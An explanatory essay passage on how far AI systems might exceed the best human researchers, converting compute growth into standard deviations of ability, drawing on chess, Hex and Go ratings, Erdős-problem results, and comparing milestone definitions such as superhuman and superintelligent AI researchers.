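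The same system then entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for the best school-age programmers, and placed at the 49th percentile. On Codeforces, it had been 2 SDs above the median. The contests have different rules, but much of that gap must come from the stronger competition at the olympiad.

### Brain size

A much higher estimate comes from human brains. People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on IQ tests, and Greenblatt treats brain size as a kind of compute. His calculation has three steps:

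1. One SD of brain size is about 12% more volume, so a brain ten times as large would be log(10) / log(1.12), or about 20 SDs, above average.
2. Each SD of brain size goes with about 0.3 SDs of IQ.
3. A tenfold larger brain would therefore add 20 × 0.3, or 6 SDs of IQ.

This gives 6 SDs per OOM if training compute is proportional to brain size. But under the Chinchilla recipe, half of each OOM goes to more training text instead of a larger network, so the figure falls to 3 SDs.

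Larger brains might also have more connections per unit of volume. If connections grow with the square of volume, a 12% larger brain has 25% more of them, and the estimate falls to 3 SDs per OOM even before any allowance for training text. Greenblatt gives 5 SDs for a middle case with 19% more connections, but the same arithmetic gives about 4.

Davidson and Houlden give a similar figure in a footnote to Forethought's paper. They estimate that doubling the computation in a human's lifetime of learning would add about 30 IQ points, so a tenfold increase would add about 100. One SD is 15 IQ points, so this is about 6.7 SDs per OOM.

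The calculation extrapolates to brains ten times the average size, though nearly everyone's brain is within about 25% of the average. The correlation also may not be causal. Ageing shrinks the brain and lowers IQ scores in other ways too, and harmful mutations may do the same, so part of the 0.3 probably isn't an effect of size. On the other hand, the calculation may underestimate the gain for AI, because a company can give a larger model more data, whereas a larger brain doesn't come with more experience to learn from. Greenblatt mentions all of these points and puts more weight on the record of machine learning.

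He still raises his figure from about 1 SD per OOM to 1.2 because of the brain estimate. Another reason he gives for going above 1 is that if AI systems had fully automated AI research, that would itself suggest extra effective compute was improving them a lot. He expects smaller gains for today's models, and says he would be sympathetic to a lower estimate even after full automation.

| Evidence | SDs per OOM | SDs in 6 OOMs |
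|---|---|---|
| Average of Greenblatt's exams | 0.8–1.2 | 5–7 |
| Plastic surgery exam | 2.5–3.8 | 15–23 |
| Codeforces, o1-preview to o1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Codeforces, o1 to o3 | 1.65 | 10 |
| Brain size | 3–6 | 18–36 |
| Greenblatt's choice | 1.2 | 7.2 |

His choice is near the low end of the table, which is reasonable because the highest figures come from one narrow exam and a comparison with a different kind of learning system.

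### Two routes to seven SDs

At 1.2 SDs per OOM, 6 OOMs add 7.2 SDs. Greenblatt's AI researchers start about 0.5 SDs below the best human in AI research and 1 SD below in other research fields, so they would end up about 6 SDs above the best human, or 11 above the median of the profession. He suggests picturing an improvement over the best professional as large as the gap between the median professional and the best, plus another SD.

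Greenblatt thinks human variation stops around 7 to 9 SDs above the median without aggressive genetic engineering, so searching more Earths wouldn't turn up anyone beyond that range. The formula therefore no longer describes people at 11 SDs, where it gives about 3 × 10²¹ Earths.

His second estimate is based on years of progress. Suppose AI systems took two years to go from the level of an AI company's median employee to the level of its best few researchers. If full automation then brings five years of progress, the systems improve by another 5/2 = 2.5 times that gap. In a field of 2 million, he puts the median employee 1.5 SDs above the field's median and the best few 4.5 SDs above it. The gap is therefore 3 SDs, and the total improvement is 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 SDs.

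The routes aren't independent, so the match with 7.2 is less reassuring than it looks. The five years and the 6 OOMs are the same forecast in different units, at his rate of 1.2 OOMs a year. The only new input is the two years, which he supposes for his example. Crossing 3 SDs in two years is 1.5 SDs a year, or about 1.3 SDs per OOM, so the second route agrees with the first because he chose a crossing time that fits it. In his example of an accelerated 2027, the same gap takes three years of ordinary progress, which would bring the total down to 5 SDs.

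The second route could provide real evidence if someone measured how long the crossing takes. A reader of the post tried this with a virology test that ranks AI models against human experts. The best score rose from the 43rd percentile for GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, to the 94th for o3 in April 2025, or about 0.9 SDs a year. At that pace, closing a 3-SD gap would take more than three years, and five years of progress would add 4.5 SDs. This estimate uses a measured rate, but virology isn't AI research, and five years is a long extrapolation from less than two years of data.

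### Three times which gap?

In their Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden instead describe the same millionfold increase as putting each AI researcher ahead of the top human expert by about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one. In a footnote, they derive this from Greenblatt's rank model, in which six OOMs improve an AI's rank by about 8 OOMs. They assume that the median technical employee of a leading AI company ranks about 1,000th in the world, 3 OOMs below the best. Dividing 8 by 3 gives 2.7, which they round to 3.

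This estimate assumes that the AI systems start level with the top expert. If they start as the tenth best, as Greenblatt supposes, they need one OOM of rank to catch up, and their lead is 7/3, or about 2.3, gaps. The estimate also relies on the model that Greenblatt considers too slow beyond the human range.

Counting in SDs does not settle the number, because it depends on who the median expert is:

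| The median expert is | Distance below the best | Gaps in 7.2 SDs |
|---|---|---|
| the median of all 2 million professionals | 5 SDs | 1.4 |
| an AI company's median employee, by Greenblatt's estimate | 3 SDs | 2.4 |
| the 1,000th best in the world | 1.6 SDs | 4.5 |

An employee at 1.5 SDs, where Greenblatt puts the median, would rank about 130,000th in the field, far below 1,000th. So "three times the gap" can describe quite different amounts of progress unless the writer specifies whose ability marks the lower end.

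### Do people and AI share a scale?

All these conversions assume that ability varies along the same dimension in people and AI systems. Among people, someone in the top 1% on one difficult test usually does well on others, so the score is evidence of how well they would do work the test doesn't include.

GPT-4 broke this pattern. OpenAI reported that it scored above the 99th percentile in the semifinal of the US biology olympiad and below the 5th on Codeforces. Those scores are about 4 SDs apart, more than three times the average gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on Greenblatt's exams. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, the gap is equivalent to more than 3 OOMs of effective compute. Greenblatt expects such unevenness to continue, with AI systems radically superhuman at some parts of a job when they match top experts at the whole job.

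One answer is to use a separate scale for each ability. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to do this for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They had a language model rate questions from school and reasoning tests by how demanding they were, on levels from 0 to 5. Other language models then estimated from test-takers' results what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly.

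The original scales assumed that each level would cut that share tenfold. The estimated cut was instead about 32-fold for the amount of material a question involves, 17-fold for attention and 5-fold for knowledge, with hardly any change for comprehension. A 20-fold improvement in rank would therefore be less than one level on the scale for amount of material but almost two on the scale for knowledge. After adjusting for this, Romero and colleagues found that current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

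The finding that steps differ in size is more reliable than the particular numbers. When the researchers checked the language models' estimates against known results, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests but 12 to 16 points on an international school exam. There were also few hard questions, and the higher levels of social reasoning came out easier than the lower ones. School tests also can't distinguish the best researchers from very good ones.

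Newer comparisons also include too few people to measure how far a model exceeds the best of them. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compares GPT-4.5 with 555 people at judging how appropriate others would find everyday behaviour, scored by distance from the group's average rating. GPT-4.5 was closer to the average than all of them, and closer than 553 when restricted to whole-number ratings, as the participants were. Predicting average opinion is a narrow skill, but the larger problem is that the best of 555 people is only about 2.9 SDs above the median, and once a model passes that level, its percentile stays at 100 however much it improves.

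We would need to test about a billion people to directly observe a lead of 6 SDs over the median, and more than 10²⁷ people to observe Greenblatt's 11 SDs.

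## What happened in fields where AI passed the best humans?

Chess and Go give us the best record of what more compute does above the human range, because programs that beat every human can still be rated by playing each other. In both games, ratings kept rising after programs passed the best humans.

### Elo ratings

Most of the evidence uses Elo, the rating system of tournament chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player is d points ahead of another, the stronger player's expected score is

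expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of about 91%. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and an 800-point lead 99%. This is the same S-curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the opponent's rating in place of the benchmark's difficulty.

Elo can measure progress for as long as programs keep getting better at beating each other. It assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C even more often. This is false in rock-paper-scissors, so Elo ratings mean nothing there. Elo also counts only results, so a program whose moves are only slightly better can be rated far higher if it wins almost every game.

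### Chess

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), from the research project AI Impacts, puts the human range between about 800 Elo points for a beginner and 2882 for Magnus Carlsen at his peak. A program had reached 800 by 1957. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. In 2006 the program Rybka passed the top of the human range with 2902. By 2020 the best program had 3558, which is 676 points above Carlsen's peak and implies an expected score of 98% against him.

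Programs gained about 43 rating points a year as they improved from beginner to champion level, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. The 1957 rating comes from an unsourced graph, and ratings on a list of computer programs may not be exactly comparable to human ratings. Even so, nothing suggests that progress slowed once programs passed the best human.

AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* reports that chess programs gain 30 to 60 points with each doubling of hardware, or 100 to 200 points per OOM. At that rate, the 676-point lead is worth 3.4 to 6.8 OOMs of hardware, so chess may already show what six OOMs beyond the best human look like.

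Six OOMs would add 600 to 1,200 points. An average player has about 1500 points, so that is 43% to 87% of the gap between an average player and Carlsen. Greenblatt's figure for research professionals is 7.2 SDs in six OOMs, which is about 140% of the gap between the median and the best. So chess programs have gained much less from hardware than he expects AI researchers to gain from effective compute.

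Hardware and software both contributed to the rise. If hardware speed doubled every two years, it doubled about 25 times from 1957 to 2006, which would account for 740 to 1,470 points. Software would account for the other 630 to 1,370, or 30% to 65% of the total. This rough estimate assumes that each doubling adds the same number of points at every level of play, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

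### Hex

The chess figures come from many different programs and machines over several decades. Andy Jones ran a much better controlled experiment with the board game Hex for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones chose it because the rules are simple and he could make the game harder by enlarging the board.

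Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method that needs no human examples. The network suggests moves, and a search looks ahead from the most promising ones. The program plays better with the search than the network would alone, so games played with the search are useful training data for the network. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. Jones saved 2,800 versions of his networks at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games against each other.

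On boards from 3×3 to 9×9, the best rating rose by about 500 points for each OOM of training compute. Doubling the compute therefore adds about 150 points, enough to win 70% of games against the older version. Jones rounds this to two thirds and notes that the same result holds in a simple game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins.

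The rating rose along a straight line until the programs played perfectly, and then it stopped rising. Jones compared them with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and did not test them against people. But wherever the best human would fall on that line, the gain per OOM was the same just below that level as just above it.

Bigger boards leave more room for improvement. Adding one row and one column widens the gap between random and perfect play by about 500 points, and multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about 7. If that pattern continued, six OOMs more compute would take a program from perfect play on a 9×9 board to perfect play on a 16×16 one.

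Programs could also make up for less training with more search. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 15, down to the point where the program looked at a single position. At that rate, a program with six OOMs less training would need about 11 million times as much search. Jones varied the search only from 1 to 512 positions, or 2.7 OOMs, so his results don't show that the trade would hold that far.

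Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that ratings in the simple games Connect Four and Pentago also rose with the logarithm of compute, at similar rates in the two games.

### Go

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that it passed human level within a couple of days and five million games, then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. That earlier version had an Elo rating of 3739, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5185 after 40 days of training.

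In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt uses the rating curve from one Go program's training run to measure how fast it crossed the top of the human range. The program had about 2400 points after 15 hours, which he takes to be the level of the 1,000th-best human, and about 4000 after 40 hours, somewhat better than the best human. Assuming that between 100,000 and a million people play Go seriously, he estimates the improvement at about 1.9 SDs. Reaching the higher rating took 2.7 times as much compute (40/15), so the rate is about 4 SDs per OOM.

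He distrusts this figure for several reasons:

- Go programs had historically moved through the human range more slowly than 4 SDs per OOM would imply, and he suspects that the original AlphaGo did too.
- Developers change the settings of a training run as it goes on, which can make progress late in the run look faster than it would be in separate runs.
- The network may have been the wrong size for the compute it had used at each point. The final AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and seems to have needed more compute to reach both 2400 and 4000 points.

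Jones's experiment shows why a single run is misleading. Each of his networks improved slowly at first, then quickly, and then hardly at all, but the best rating across all the networks rose by a steady 500 points per OOM. A large network starts out worse than a small one with the same compute, so it has to improve faster than 500 points per OOM to catch up. The Go run gained 1,600 points between hours 15 and 40, a span of 0.43 OOMs, which is about 3,750 points per OOM.

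Above human level, the gains look smaller. Going from 4,000 points after 40 hours to 5,185 after 40 days is a gain of 1,185 points for 24 times as much training time, or about 860 points per OOM. The gain per OOM of compute is probably lower, because the 40-day run used the larger network. This doesn't show that passing the best human caused a slowdown, because the earlier, larger figure was inflated.

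| Evidence | Compute that grew | Points per OOM | Expected score against a version with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | hardware | 100–200 | 64–76% |
| Hex, best of many networks | training | 500 | 95% |
| Go, 40 hours to 40 days | training | at most about 860 | at most about 99% |
| Go, hours 15 to 40 of one run | training | about 3,750 | over 99.9% |

An OOM is worth at least 2.5 times as many points in Hex as in chess. Part of the difference comes from the kind of compute, since faster hardware lets a chess program search further but doesn't improve its judgement of a position. Greenblatt thinks the gain in Go might also be closer to 1 SD per OOM for a program that can't search while it plays. He isn't sure whether a program with or without search is the better comparison for AI research.

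He guesses that the best Go program we could train today, with 10²⁵ FLOP, would be 3 to 8 OOMs of effective compute past the point where programs first beat the best human. Such a program would be a good test of a six-OOM lead, but nobody has had much reason to build it.

### How wide is the human range?

The forecasts in OOMs are easier to picture if we know how many OOMs separate ordinary people from the best. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes an argument, defended by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is small compared with the range of possible minds, so AI should cross it quickly. AI Impacts tested this by checking how long AI took to cross the human range in particular tasks, with figures up to 2020.

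| Task | Beginner to the best humans | Further progress by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 49 years | 14 years |
| English draughts | about 38 years | 13 years, ending in perfect play |
| Go | over 30 years | 3 years |
| StarCraft | about 20 years, to high professional level | not measured |
| Naming objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 3 years | 5 years |

The evidence from games doesn't fit the idea that human ability spans a narrow range. At 100 to 200 rating points per order of magnitude (OOM) of hardware, the 2,082 points between a chess beginner and Carlsen correspond to 10 to 21 OOMs. Six OOMs would cover less than two thirds of that gap.

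The ImageNet comparison, which seems to show the opposite, used a less demanding human standard. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) takes its beginner level from five people who tried the task casually, and its expert level from the better of two trained annotators. Nobody spends a lifetime competing to name objects in photographs, so an outstanding human might do much better. The dates in Go are also approximate. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) could only establish that programs were better than beginners by 1987, so crossing the human range may have taken much longer than 30 years.

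We can't convert the years in the table directly into OOMs, because the growth of compute and the number of researchers differed too much between tasks. AI Impacts also gives reasons why general AI might cross the range faster than game programs did. Chess and Go programs may have improved mainly through better hardware, while general AI improves through algorithms and data. Human thinking may also benefit more from extra compute than chess programs do. Doubling brain size is worth about 300 Elo points by a very rough calculation, at least five times the gain from doubling a chess program's hardware.

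The brain calculation has the same weaknesses as the one Greenblatt uses for IQ. But language models have already moved through the human range faster than chess programs did. GPT-3.5 scored near the bottom of bar exam takers and GPT-4 near the top, and Greenblatt estimates that 1 to 1.5 OOMs separate the two models. The width of the human range in OOMs therefore depends on the task and the method, so a figure from one game can't be applied to every task.

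### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the field most like these games. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and there are many problems that no person has solved.

Paul Erdős, one of the leading mathematicians of the 20th century, posed hundreds of problems, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turned 68 of them into a benchmark for Epoch AI. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the catalogue of Erdős problems, picked ones that seemed especially difficult and interesting. If a person had solved any of the 68, the solution would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal.

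Five AI models each had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, or roughly $10,000 each when its failed attempts are included.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. These brought total spending to over $220,000, one OOM more than the roughly $20,000 spent on the main test, and raised the number of problems solved from two to five. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three. It failed to solve most of the remaining problems in any of 172 attempts.

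The oldest of the five dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two have this property. For example, no two selections from 1, 2, 4 and 8 add up to the same total. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2^n as we like.

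Astra showed an ability on that problem that no person had shown, but this doesn't place it above the best mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to existing methods, one that everyone had missed. The benchmark also has no human score. Probably no mathematician could solve two of these problems in 72 hours each, but mathematicians normally work on such problems for years and choose the ones that suit them.

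Requiring proofs in Lean may also hide some of what the models can do. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an earlier OpenAI proof about distances between points in a plane took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the extra length came from proving a known result that Lean's library did not contain.

Progress since then has been fast. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) benchmark page listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI, which published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 sets of results. If each group answers one problem, the model made progress on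 about 9% of the problems. The average result took as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Not all of these results are reliable. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after publishing them, and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

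A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement in a Lean proof matches the real problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained after an earlier OpenAI announcement. Bloom checked the formal statements that Epoch AI wrote for its benchmark, so the solutions there are better evidence than most company announcements.

OpenAI's most famous claim is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the speed in a smooth flow could grow without limit. In September the company published a proof that it can, and a version of the proof in Lean. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. When OpenAI announced the result, nobody outside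 the company had verified it, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not accepted it.

These results are strong evidence that AI can go beyond what mathematicians have already proved. We can't use them to estimate how much each OOM adds, because OpenAI has not published training compute and scores on the same problems for a series of models. Unsolved problems also have no common scale of difficulty, so going from 2 solutions to 17 can't be converted into anything like Elo points.

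### From games to research

Games are unusually easy to learn by practice. The rules determine exactly who won, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. Practice also takes very little time and hardware. Jones could run about 1,000 games of Hex per second on a single graphics card, whereas an experiment in AI research may occupy a company's chips for a month.

Some parts of AI research are still a lot like a game, because the AI can measure the result and try again. Examples are making a program run faster and reaching a given loss with less compute. For that work, the steady gains in chess and Hex are a good reason to expect no sudden slowdown at the level of the best human. They don't give a reliable number of points or SDs per OOM, since that number differs even between games.

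Proving theorems is similar in that Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but it has no equivalent of an evenly matched opponent. An AI learns little from failing to prove a difficult theorem, so it needs a supply of problems just within its reach to keep improving.

Choosing what to work on is further from a game than either. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and they cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the right intermediate statement is often much harder than proving it. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model came up with some of its own questions, but OpenAI has not said whether it did. In AI research, a good choice of question may take months to produce results, and the researcher rarely finds out where a different question would have led. An AI can't practise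 that choice millions of times, so the record in games is weak evidence about how much an OOM would improve its research taste.

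## Which milestones lie beyond the best human researchers?

Instead of putting ability on a continuous scale, some forecasters define a series of milestones and estimate when AI will reach each one. The most detailed series comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly does without the term AGI, which different people define differently, and uses five narrower milestones:

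- An automated coder (AC) can do all of an AI company's coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do all of its research, with research taste equal to the best human researcher's.
- A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median one.
- A top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work.
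- An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

AC, SAR and SIAR concern AI research only, while TED-AI and ASI concern cognitive work in general. An AI could therefore become a SIAR before a TED-AI, for example if it chose experiments better than any person but still read floor plans worse than an architect.

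### Budgets and job tests

More exactly, an AI counts as an automated coder if, placed in a present-day AI company and given 5% of its compute, it would do as much coding by itself as the company's human programmers would without AI. A SAR must pass this test and, with 1% of the compute, also supply as much research taste as the company would have if all its researchers were as good as its best one. The compute budget for taste is smaller because companies currently spend more human labour on coding than on choosing and interpreting experiments.

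The coding test is weaker than the phrase "full automation of coding" suggests. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restates it so that an AI passes if the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Suppose the engineers alone could finish 100 features a year, AI alone 110, and both together 1,000. The AI would pass, even though laying off the engineers would cut the company's output by 89%. The same AI would fail Greenblatt's test for full automation, which allows a slowdown of less than 5%.

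In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published estimates of how much AI will speed up human engineers by the time it becomes an automated coder. Kokotajlo expected them to be about 20 times as fast, and the median in the project's full model was 32. If AI alone only just matches unaided engineers at that point, nearly all of the speed-up still depends on keeping the engineers.

The forecasters' TED-AI milestone requires an AI that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if it had a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must be able to do any 10% of those jobs at once, but not necessarily all of them, using half of the country's AI-relevant compute.

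This job test looks easier to pass than the definition it is supposed to make precise. A job usually requires an ordinary worker's skill, not a top expert's. AI researchers are also a tiny share of remote workers, so the exempt 5% could include all of them. The project calls its translation from AI research ability to general ability very rough.

An ASI must do the same 95% of jobs at a level far above the best human. The forecasters measure that level from a hypothetical median professional, the person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SAT had trained for the job. Without this rule, the standard would depend on how many people enter a profession and how good they are.

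### How far up is a SIAR?

"Twice as far ahead" needs a unit, and the AI Futures Project uses SDs. It converts an AI's ability into SDs in three steps:

1. Imagine drawing researchers without limit from the process that produced the company's own, as if from parallel Earths.
2. Find the share p of these researchers who are worse than the AI.
3. Convert that share into SDs above the median with the inverse of the normal distribution, s = Φ⁻¹(p).

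An AI is a SIAR when

s(SIAR) − s(best) = 2 × (s(best) − s(median))

The median researcher is at 0, so a SIAR must be three times as many SDs above the median as the best researcher. In a company of 1,000, the best researcher is at about the 99.9th percentile, or 3.1 SDs. A SIAR is then at 9.3 SDs, a level that about one researcher in 10²⁰ would reach, or one in 10¹⁷ companies of that size.

| Researchers in the company | Best researcher | SIAR | Imagined researchers as good as a SIAR |
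|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 SDs | 7.0 SDs | 1 in 700 billion |
| 1,000 | 3.1 SDs | 9.3 SDs | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 10,000 | 3.7 SDs | 11.2 SDs | 1 in 3 × 10²⁸ |

The standard therefore rises as the company hires more people of the same quality. It also depends heavily on the company's best person. If that person resigned, the next best of the 1,000 would be at about 2.9 SDs, and the same AI would need 8.6 SDs instead of 9.3.

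The same rule sets a much higher threshold for ASI because the comparison group is larger. The best of 2 million trained people would be 4.9 SDs above the median, so an ASI would have to be 14.7 SDs above it, a level that fewer than one person in 10⁴⁸ would reach.

### What changed after AI 2027

AI 2027 (April 2025) contained the forecasters' earlier series of milestones, which started with a *superhuman coder*, followed by a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). To count as a superhuman coder, an AI had to finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as an AI company's best programmer, and the company had to be able to run 30 times as many copies as it had human researchers, using 5% of its compute. The SAR and SIAR had to meet the same standard in research. Speed was measured by finished work, so an AI that thought less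 than 30 times as fast could still qualify if it wasted less effort.

An automated coder only has to match the human staff, so it could fall short of the older milestone by a factor of 30 × 30 = 900 or more.

The newer definition of SAR doesn't require the extra copies and speed either. The AI Futures Project doesn't explain why it dropped this requirement, but it's probably because it now treats research taste and coding separately, and expects better taste to drive most of a software intelligence explosion. If a milestone combined skill with a huge workforce, it would be hard to tell which one caused faster progress.

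The older series also defined the gap between researchers by the value of their work. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that this value follows a lognormal distribution, so equal steps in SDs multiply it by equal factors. They asked eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best person instead of the median one. Counting only research taste, the median answer was 3.25 times. On a logarithmic scale, a SIAR is twice that gap above the best human, so it would get about 10 times (3.25 squared) as much progress out of its experiments. By August 2026 Lifland had raised his estimate of the human gap to a factor of 4, which makes a SIAR 16 times as good as the best human.

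The old and new definitions of the gap agree if taste is lognormal. Otherwise, an AI's taste could be rare enough to meet the new definition but not valuable enough to meet the old one, or the reverse.

The test for ASI has become easier to pass in one respect. AI 2027 required a system to be far better than the best professional at every cognitive task, while the newer test covers 95% of remote jobs.

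### Milestones built on other principles

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three types of superintelligence by what makes them superior to people. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. By these definitions, the SAR of AI 2027 was already a speed and collective superintelligence within AI research, and the SIAR added quality. Davidson and Houlden's full automation adds speed and numbers but no skill.

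*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks AI by the share of skilled adults it matches or outperforms. An "expert" system reaches at least the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. These levels are comparatively easy to test because there are people to compare the systems with. But the top level has no upper limit, so it would include both a chess program one Elo point better than Magnus Carlsen and one 676 points better.

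More recently, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, informally describes ASI as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans. At the far end of the paper's scale is Universal AI, a mathematical ideal that theorists understand well but that no real computer could run.

Comparing AI with organisations partly solves the problem of measuring ability beyond that of individuals, because a company of 10,000 people can do things that no one can do alone. But an AI system could outperform the company by using many agents rather than by having better ideas. Genewein and colleagues count large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes to artificial superintelligence, so reaching their superintelligence milestone wouldn't show that any single agent was smarter than the best human.

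| Milestone | Skill | Speed and copies | Cost | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation (Davidson and Houlden) | equal to the people replaced | 30 copies each, at 30× speed | open | AI research |
| SAR (AI 2027) | best researcher | 30× the staff, at 30× speed | 5% of company compute | AI research |
| AC (AI Futures Project) | enough to match the staff's output | open | 5% of company compute | coding |
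| SAR (AI Futures Project) | best researcher's taste | enough to replace the staff | 1% for taste, 5% for coding | AI research |
| SIAR (AI Futures Project) | 3× the best researcher's distance from the median | as for SAR | as for SAR | AI research |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | top experts | any 10% of the jobs at once | half of US AI compute | 95% of remote jobs |
| ASI (AI Futures Project) | 3× the best human's distance from the median | open | a large technology company's resources | 95% of remote jobs |
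| Speed superintelligence (Bostrom) | human | much faster | open | general |
| Collective superintelligence (Bostrom) | open for each member | very many members | open | general |
| Quality superintelligence (Bostrom) | vastly above human | at least human speed | open | general |
| Superhuman AGI (Morris and colleagues) | above every human | open | open | wide range of non-physical tasks |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | above large organisations | open | open | very broad |

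When two forecasters predict "superintelligence", one may mean a very fast workforce of human-level researchers and the other a single system with abilities no person has.

### Could anyone tell?

To observe the automated coder directly, a company would have to compare its output without AI to its output without engineers, and no company is likely to run that experiment. Without an experiment, AI's effect is hard to measure, and estimates of how much it already speeds up engineers differ widely. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study in which engineers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR considered this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 times in an April 2026 survey, and Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of 2 times.

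Research taste is even harder to observe. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark uses the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers to test how well models judge research proposals. The researchers often disagree, so the benchmark concentrates on cases where they agree and scores a model by how often it agrees with them. This can show that a model is approaching expert judgement but not that it has passed it, because a model that noticed a flaw every expert had missed would lose points.

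*TastyBench*, a LessWrong project described in *tastybench toward measuring research taste in llm*, instead tests whether models can predict which approaches will succeed, measuring success by how quickly papers collect citations. A model could beat every human at that. But citation speed also depends on how fashionable a subject is, and unpublished ideas have no citations.

The most relevant result so far is P-Zero Research's preliminary finding, reported by the AI Futures Project, that Claude Opus 5 matches "expert humans" on research-taste tasks with verifiable answers. This is some evidence of progress towards a SAR, but matching experts is easier than matching the best researcher in a leading company, and many important research decisions have no quickly verifiable answer.

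Predicting the results of experiments before anyone runs them would be a better test for a SIAR, because its score wouldn't depend on human opinion. If an AI predicted results more accurately than every researcher in the company, we would know it was ahead. We still couldn't say whether it was at 4 SDs or 9.3, since no group of people is large enough to show the difference.

Kokotajlo and Lifland look instead at AI's effects, estimating how many times faster AI software improves with AI's help than it would with human researchers alone. Measuring this would require an identical company that did its research without AI. They also point out that the speed-up becomes infinite, and so stops making sense as a measure, once AI makes discoveries that people alone would never have made. They admit that they don't know how to handle this.

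### Measuring past the last human

The formula for a SIAR has a similar problem. Greenblatt thinks human variation ends around 7 to 9 SDs above a profession's median. If it ends below 9.3 SDs in the company's case, even unlimited sampling would never produce a researcher as good as a SIAR. An AI slightly better than the best possible human would outperform 100% of the sample, and Φ⁻¹(100%) is infinite. Taken literally, the definition would count that AI as a SIAR and rate it the same as any better AI.

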